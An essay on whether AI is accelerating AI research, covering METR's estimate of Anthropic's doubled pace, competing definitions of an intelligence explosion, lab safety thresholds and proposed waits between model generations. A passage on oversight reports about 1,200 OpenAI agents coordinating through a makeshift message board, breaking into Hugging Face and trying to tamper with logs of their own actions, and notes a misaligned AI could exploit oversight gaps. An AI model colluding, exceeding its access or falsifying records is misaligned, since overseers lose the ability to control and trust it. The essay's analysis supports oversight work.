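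According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

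Estimates for research as a whole were much lower. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it estimated that the overall speed-up was "well short of" twofold. In its August risk report, the company said research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The two sets of figures can both be roughly right, because even a very productive researcher has to wait for experiments. Kwa guessed that research as a whole would become twice as fast when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. At that rate, each doubling of their productivity speeds up research by a little under 1.5 times, so a 12-fold gain should make research about four times as fast. The speedup could be smaller. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of a project's sequential work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project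 goes only twice as fast.

### METR's estimate that the pace has doubled

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

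The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates in much the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to such an index, so a steady rise means efficiency is growing exponentially, and a rise twice as fast means it is doubling in half the time.

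Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it included newer, unreleased models. Anyone who looks only at released models will therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR itself points out weaknesses in the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make progress in any later year look fast by comparison. But METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

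METR's independence makes the estimate more credible. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

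That is a reasonable motive, but the public has only METR's judgement and a single index. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about how to read the evidence.

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, is an independent check, though not a very good one for late 2026. According to Anthropic's June essay, the horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The essay's three example models had horizons of four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. That is four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't show an acceleration in the second year. METR also found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what its existing tasks can measure,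 so the time horizon is a poor way to find out whether progress is still speeding up.

### How much of the rise AI caused

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. Most of AI's help went to people who were still doing the research. Claude's 26% share could not explain a doubling by itself, since Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from that share to 1.35 times. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

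There is a rival explanation, because the pace of AI progress had nearly doubled once before, when AI was doing very little research.

| Measure | Start of the faster trend | Pace compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9× | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks in METR's tests | October 2024 | 1.4× | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's own index | October 2025 | 1.9× | METR |

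Epoch AI links the first two accelerations to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI later analyzed four measures and found that three had sped up, while the fourth showed no acceleration. The three were best described by giving reasoning models a separate trend, two to three times as steep as that of other models. In 2024 Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so human researchers deserve almost all the credit for reasoning models.

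People can also double the pace by finding a better training method, so a doubling is not by itself a sign that AI is improving AI. METR allows for this and thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its argument that AI contributes to the current pace depends heavily on the interviews and on evidence that Anthropic removed.

Growth in compute and staff further complicates the attribution. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But that compute kept growing, as did other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

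Steady growth in these inputs cannot easily explain why progress sped up, but it can explain much of the progress itself. Suppose that before October 2025, half of the progress came from more compute and half from better software. If compute kept contributing the same amount, software must have improved three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. The table shows what would happen if compute then stopped growing, for METR's central estimate and the two other values it considered plausible. It probably overstates how fast progress would be, because software research would probably slow down too without more chips for experiments.

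| Overall pace now | Software's pace now | Overall pace if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 0.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 1.5× |
| 3× | 5× | 2.5× |

At the low end, progress would be slower than before the acceleration. At the other two values it would still be faster, but self-sustaining acceleration would also require the pace to keep rising from this lower level, with no growth in staff or compute. Nobody has seen what happens under those conditions, because Anthropic's inputs never stopped growing. The pace rose while people were still involved, and AI probably caused most of the rise, but this does not show that the rise would sustain itself.

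The index also doesn't show whether the pace is still climbing. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old level in October 2025 and stayed there, or risen evenly from 1 to 2.8 times that level over the following year, and the average would be the same. A single improvement in tools or methods would produce the first pattern, while the second would be expected if each better model sped up work on the next.

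### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is the best attempt so far to get around this problem. Their threshold was a productivity gain of about 15% per point of capability, and the actual gain was about 9%. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and a first draft.

The threshold is even less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 15% figure assumes that software efficiency triples each year, an estimate that covers only the first phase of training. Two estimates listed alongside it cover the whole process, including later training, and they lead to different thresholds if research effort still grows threefold a year.

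| Growth in software efficiency per year | Returns to research effort (r) | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would already be enough, but that figure is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a true twofold gain would be about 4% per point, which is too little for any row of the table.

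OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for in-house coding implies a lower r, whereas the high efficiency estimates imply a higher one. If such compute made up 5% of research spending, total research effort would have grown about 2.1-fold in those six months, instead of the 1.7-fold that Cunningham and colleagues' figure implies. With software efficiency tripling each year, r would then fall from 1 to about 0.7, and the threshold would rise to about 20% per point.

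The polls from October do not settle whether Anthropic crossed the original threshold. Staff reported that their productivity had doubled in a few months. Taken at face value, this would mean Anthropic had crossed the threshold if its best internal model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But research effort includes experiments as well as people, so it need not double when people feel twice as productive.

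METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this finding. More interviews and polls would not help much. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They found almost no public data on research spending for running AI, the category that has recently grown fastest at OpenAI.

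## Whether the exit of people or a lasting rise in pace should mark the threshold

In 2026 AI research sped up at Anthropic while people still directed most of it. That could be the start of an intelligence explosion if the threshold is a lasting rise in pace, but not if it is the exit of people from the research. The choice of threshold matters because either change can happen without the other.

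### Four combinations of people and pace

A steady pace here means a constant doubling time.

| Situation | Explosion already under way | Starts when machines replace the researchers | Starts with self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved, steady pace | yes | no | no |
| People involved, rising pace | yes | not yet | yes, if the rise sustains itself |
| People gone, steady pace | yes | yes, if their exit is the definition | no |
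| People gone, rising pace | yes | yes | yes, if the rise sustains itself |

From 1971 to 2014, people did the research that kept chips improving at a steady pace. Tyler calls this an explosion because each generation of machines helped to make the next. Those who set the threshold at the exit of people disagree because people still did the thinking, as do those who require a lasting rise in pace, because the industry needed 18 times the research effort just to keep the pace steady.

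Suppose an AI company keeps exactly 1,000 researchers and the same chips. Its software takes 8 months to double, then 6, then 4.5. After about two years, the software improves four times as fast as at the start, and all 1,000 researchers still work there. Cunningham and colleagues would call this self-sustaining acceleration, and Tyler would call it the old explosion moving faster. Anyone who sets the threshold at machines replacing the researchers would say the explosion had not started, even if AI had already passed Bostrom's crossover.

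Suppose instead that the company replaces every researcher with AI, but its software keeps doubling every 8 months because ideas become harder to find as fast as the AIs improve. If an explosion starts when an AI can build its successor alone, then one has started, although customers would notice no change. Yudkowsky would not call this an explosion, because he reserves the word for strong feedback. He expected the replacement of human researchers to cause an explosion, but he did not define an explosion as that replacement.

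A steady pace can also be very fast. If the software settled at one doubling a month, Chan and colleagues would count the jump to that pace as an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues' test would show no acceleration once the pace had settled.

Once human researchers have left and the pace of progress is rising, everyone can agree that an intelligence explosion is happening, but not on when it started. If the pace began to rise in 2026 and the last researcher left in 2031, the two criteria would give starting dates five years apart. In Solomonoff's equations, much of the acceleration would happen before the later date.

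### Problems with measuring either threshold

Whether the pace is rising can depend on the scale used to measure it, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Suppose a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent are 2 to 1 in the first year, then 4, 16 and 256 to 1 in the next three. The odds grow super-exponentially, but the program's lead on the logarithmic rating scale doubles each year, from 120 points to 241, 482 and 963, which is exponential growth.

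Ord's reliability example is more troubling. Suppose an AI gets through 96% of its working hours without an error, and this share rises by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Hours without an error | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 1 | 97% | 33 hours |
| 2 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 3 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 4 | 100% | unlimited |

The last column reaches a mathematical singularity in year 4, but only because the AI has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this column. The horizon could become infinite while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

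Measuring progress in time avoids part of this problem. If an AI reaches in one year the level that the old trend would have reached in two, the pace has doubled, whether researchers record odds or ratings. They still have to agree on how to extend the old trend and which abilities to include.

The absence of people is just as hard to define. A company could dismiss 990 of its 1,000 researchers and keep ten to approve the AI's plans. Those ten are still doing research if they reject one plan in five. If they approve every plan within a minute, they have little influence, though they could still stop the work. Under a literal test, the company could put off the threshold forever by keeping one person to sign forms. A more useful question is whether AI *could* do all the work at a reasonable cost, but answering it requires tests and forecasts instead of a count of employees.

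### What the pace tells society

The best argument for using pace to mark the threshold is that laws, courts and hospitals do not speed up along with AI. If a government needs two years to write a safety rule and AI progresses four times as fast as before, the rule arrives after what would have been eight years of progress at the old pace.

Chan and colleagues add that some defences are slower than the threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where both attack and defence are mostly digital.

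Ord warns that a faster pace also widens the gap between a leading company or state and a rival a few months behind. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace. Each new model may also be so much stronger than the last that society has no chance to learn from the mistakes of models of intermediate strength.

These arguments concern how fast progress is, not whether it keeps accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration matters because it implies that progress will soon be faster. A threshold meant to protect time for adaptation should therefore be defined by a speed of progress, and evidence of further acceleration should count as a reason to act sooner.

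### What human involvement tells overseers

Human researchers also notice when something is wrong with the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI systems produce more code and experiments to check, while researchers who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could exploit the gap. Ord worries that it might deliberately corrupt every later generation of AI.

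The risks from AI agents need attention before the last human researcher leaves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Many human researchers were still employed at the time.

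The presence of people is a poor measure of oversight. If AI makes ten times as many changes to a program and the same engineers review them, each change gets a tenth of the attention, even though people still review them all. Automation can also improve oversight, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

Human involvement may work better as an early warning, though. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets the danger threshold at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, and the warning at a doubled pace. The warning requires three years of progress in 18 months, so that a lucky few months aren't mistaken for a trend. But it could come very late, and if the pace jumped straight from normal to triple, it would come after the danger.

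Forethought therefore adds a test of whether AI can do research tasks by itself. A laboratory might pick ten such tasks and argue that an AI unable to do five of them could not speed up research much. The test only has to make it very implausible that an AI could fail it and still triple the speed of progress.

Tests of ability may give earlier warning than measurements of pace, but they aren't necessarily clearer. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

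### How AI companies have drawn the line

The leading companies' safety policies use both ideas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This definition assumes there are still human researchers to assist.

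OpenAI describes the "Critical" level as fully automated AI research, but a model can reach it in either of two ways. It can be a superhuman research scientist, or it can cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second criterion measures only pace, so a company could meet OpenAI's definition of full automation while many people still do research there.

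*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that a fivefold pace is too late a signal and that OpenAI does not define a generation or "several months". Both complaints are reasonable. If "several" means four, AI would make 20 months' worth of progress in that time, before OpenAI confirmed that it had crossed the line. The post proposes halting development instead when METR's time horizon passes two months. But two months is roughly 340 working hours, about twenty times the longest horizon METR's existing tasks can measure, so nobody could apply this rule today.

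Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that accelerates AI research and a separate one for AI that automates it.

Anthropic has changed its wording several times. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration. The rewritten policy of February 2026 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean that researchers would be twice as productive, so in April Anthropic clarified that AI capabilities as a whole had to improve twice as fast, which is much harder to meet.

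Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), either of two conditions is enough:

- **Replacement:** Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

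The condition about replacing people has become much more demanding, going from replacing a beginner to replacing the whole research staff. The condition on pace includes gains from hardware. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for ninefold progress in total. Doubling that pace means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress. Anthropic's doubled pace is then about equal to Forethought's tripled pace of software progress, at which Forethought already considers AI dangerous.

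| Policy or proposal | Test of pace | Test of what AI can do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | none | works like an engineer assisting every researcher | stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5× for several months | superhuman research scientist | halt development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | 2×, observed or expected | replaces the whole research staff | full logs of AI development, alignment checks, outside review and security research |
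| Forethought, warning signs | 2× for software | does many research tasks alone | pause unless protections are in place |

The responses partly explain the different numbers. A company can set an early threshold if crossing it means more logging and review, but will want to be surer before it halts development. Anthropic also recommends stricter protections for the whole industry at this threshold, but says it can't commit to them alone.

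On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on a speed-up it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that the pace had doubled, but the estimate's range included values both above and below the threshold.

The pace condition was therefore met long before the replacement condition, at a company where AI was doing about a quarter of the research with little supervision in August. The word "expect" let Anthropic act before the evidence was complete, but it also makes the threshold depend on a private forecast. A less cautious company could use the same wording to put off the date.

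eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed among its aims "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should not happen until it is safe. OpenAI thus treats human involvement as something to preserve. Whether people stay involved is a decision a company can make, unlike the returns to research effort, which nobody can simply choose.

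### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators and recommends using them in combination, because none tracks automation perfectly. Six of them are directly relevant to choosing between the thresholds. The weaknesses in the table follow from the companies' recent history and from how each indicator works.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
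| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | the pace of software progress | covers only abilities that tests can score |
| Compute as a share of research spending | machines replacing people | also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Number of researchers | people leaving the research | staff can grow while AI takes over more work |
| How researchers spend their time | a shift from doing research to checking it | tracking software intrudes on privacy |
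| Actions AI may take without approval | where human control formally ends | approval may be a formality |
| Defects in AI's work, by amount of review | errors that people miss | counts only the errors someone finds later |

The two simplest indicators of automation, compute's rising share of spending and a falling number of researchers, would have been misleading in recent years. OpenAI's spending on compute grew much faster than its staff between 2022 and 2025, when AI still did little of the research. And the leading companies have kept hiring quickly while AI took over most of their coding, so the number of researchers gave no sign of that change.

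The list of permitted actions is more promising, because it replaces the vague question of whether people are in the loop with specific ones, such as whether an AI can start a large training run without asking or change the tests used to judge its successor. Some of the answers are commercially sensitive, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the industry.

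Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report generation times, meaning how long one pass takes, especially for the main training of a model and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These times can be calculated from dates, without a scale of intelligence. If passes shrank from six months to three and then to six weeks, regulators would know that they had less time to react to each new model, regardless of test results. They would still need a measure of progress, because generation times don't measure how much each pass improves the AI. Companies would also need a common rule for counting passes, since they can train several models at once.

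### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating generation time in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is part of his plan for legislation, which also includes outside testing and would let the government block risky training.

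A compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. By Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out a mathematical singularity as long as companies obey the rule. If each generation were 50% better than the last, AI would improve at most about 11-fold a year with a 60-day wait and fivefold with a 90-day wait, compared with 130-fold if a generation took one month.

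But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves. If each were ten times as good as the last, four generations would bring a 10,000-fold improvement in a year. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements to one model, none large enough to count as "much stronger". The rule would also need to limit the size of each step to be effective.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. That is a fair worry about compulsory testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is a less convincing objection to the wait, which would slow the companies with the strongest models first and give their competitors time to catch up.

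Competition is also the main reason to make such a wait compulsory. Forethought's proposal for voluntary speed limits lets a company exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious rival, and in a close race many companies would believe their rivals were clearly less cautious. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that the company cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

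OpenAI's proposal, published a few hours after Amodei's, would limit the size of the steps. Developers would agree on levels of capability and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. To cross the first, they would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what the model does. OpenAI wants to define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

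InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains have been among the largest of the past two years, so a model could become far more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. A 60-day wait is much cruder, but anyone with access to a company's records can check whether 60 days have passed.
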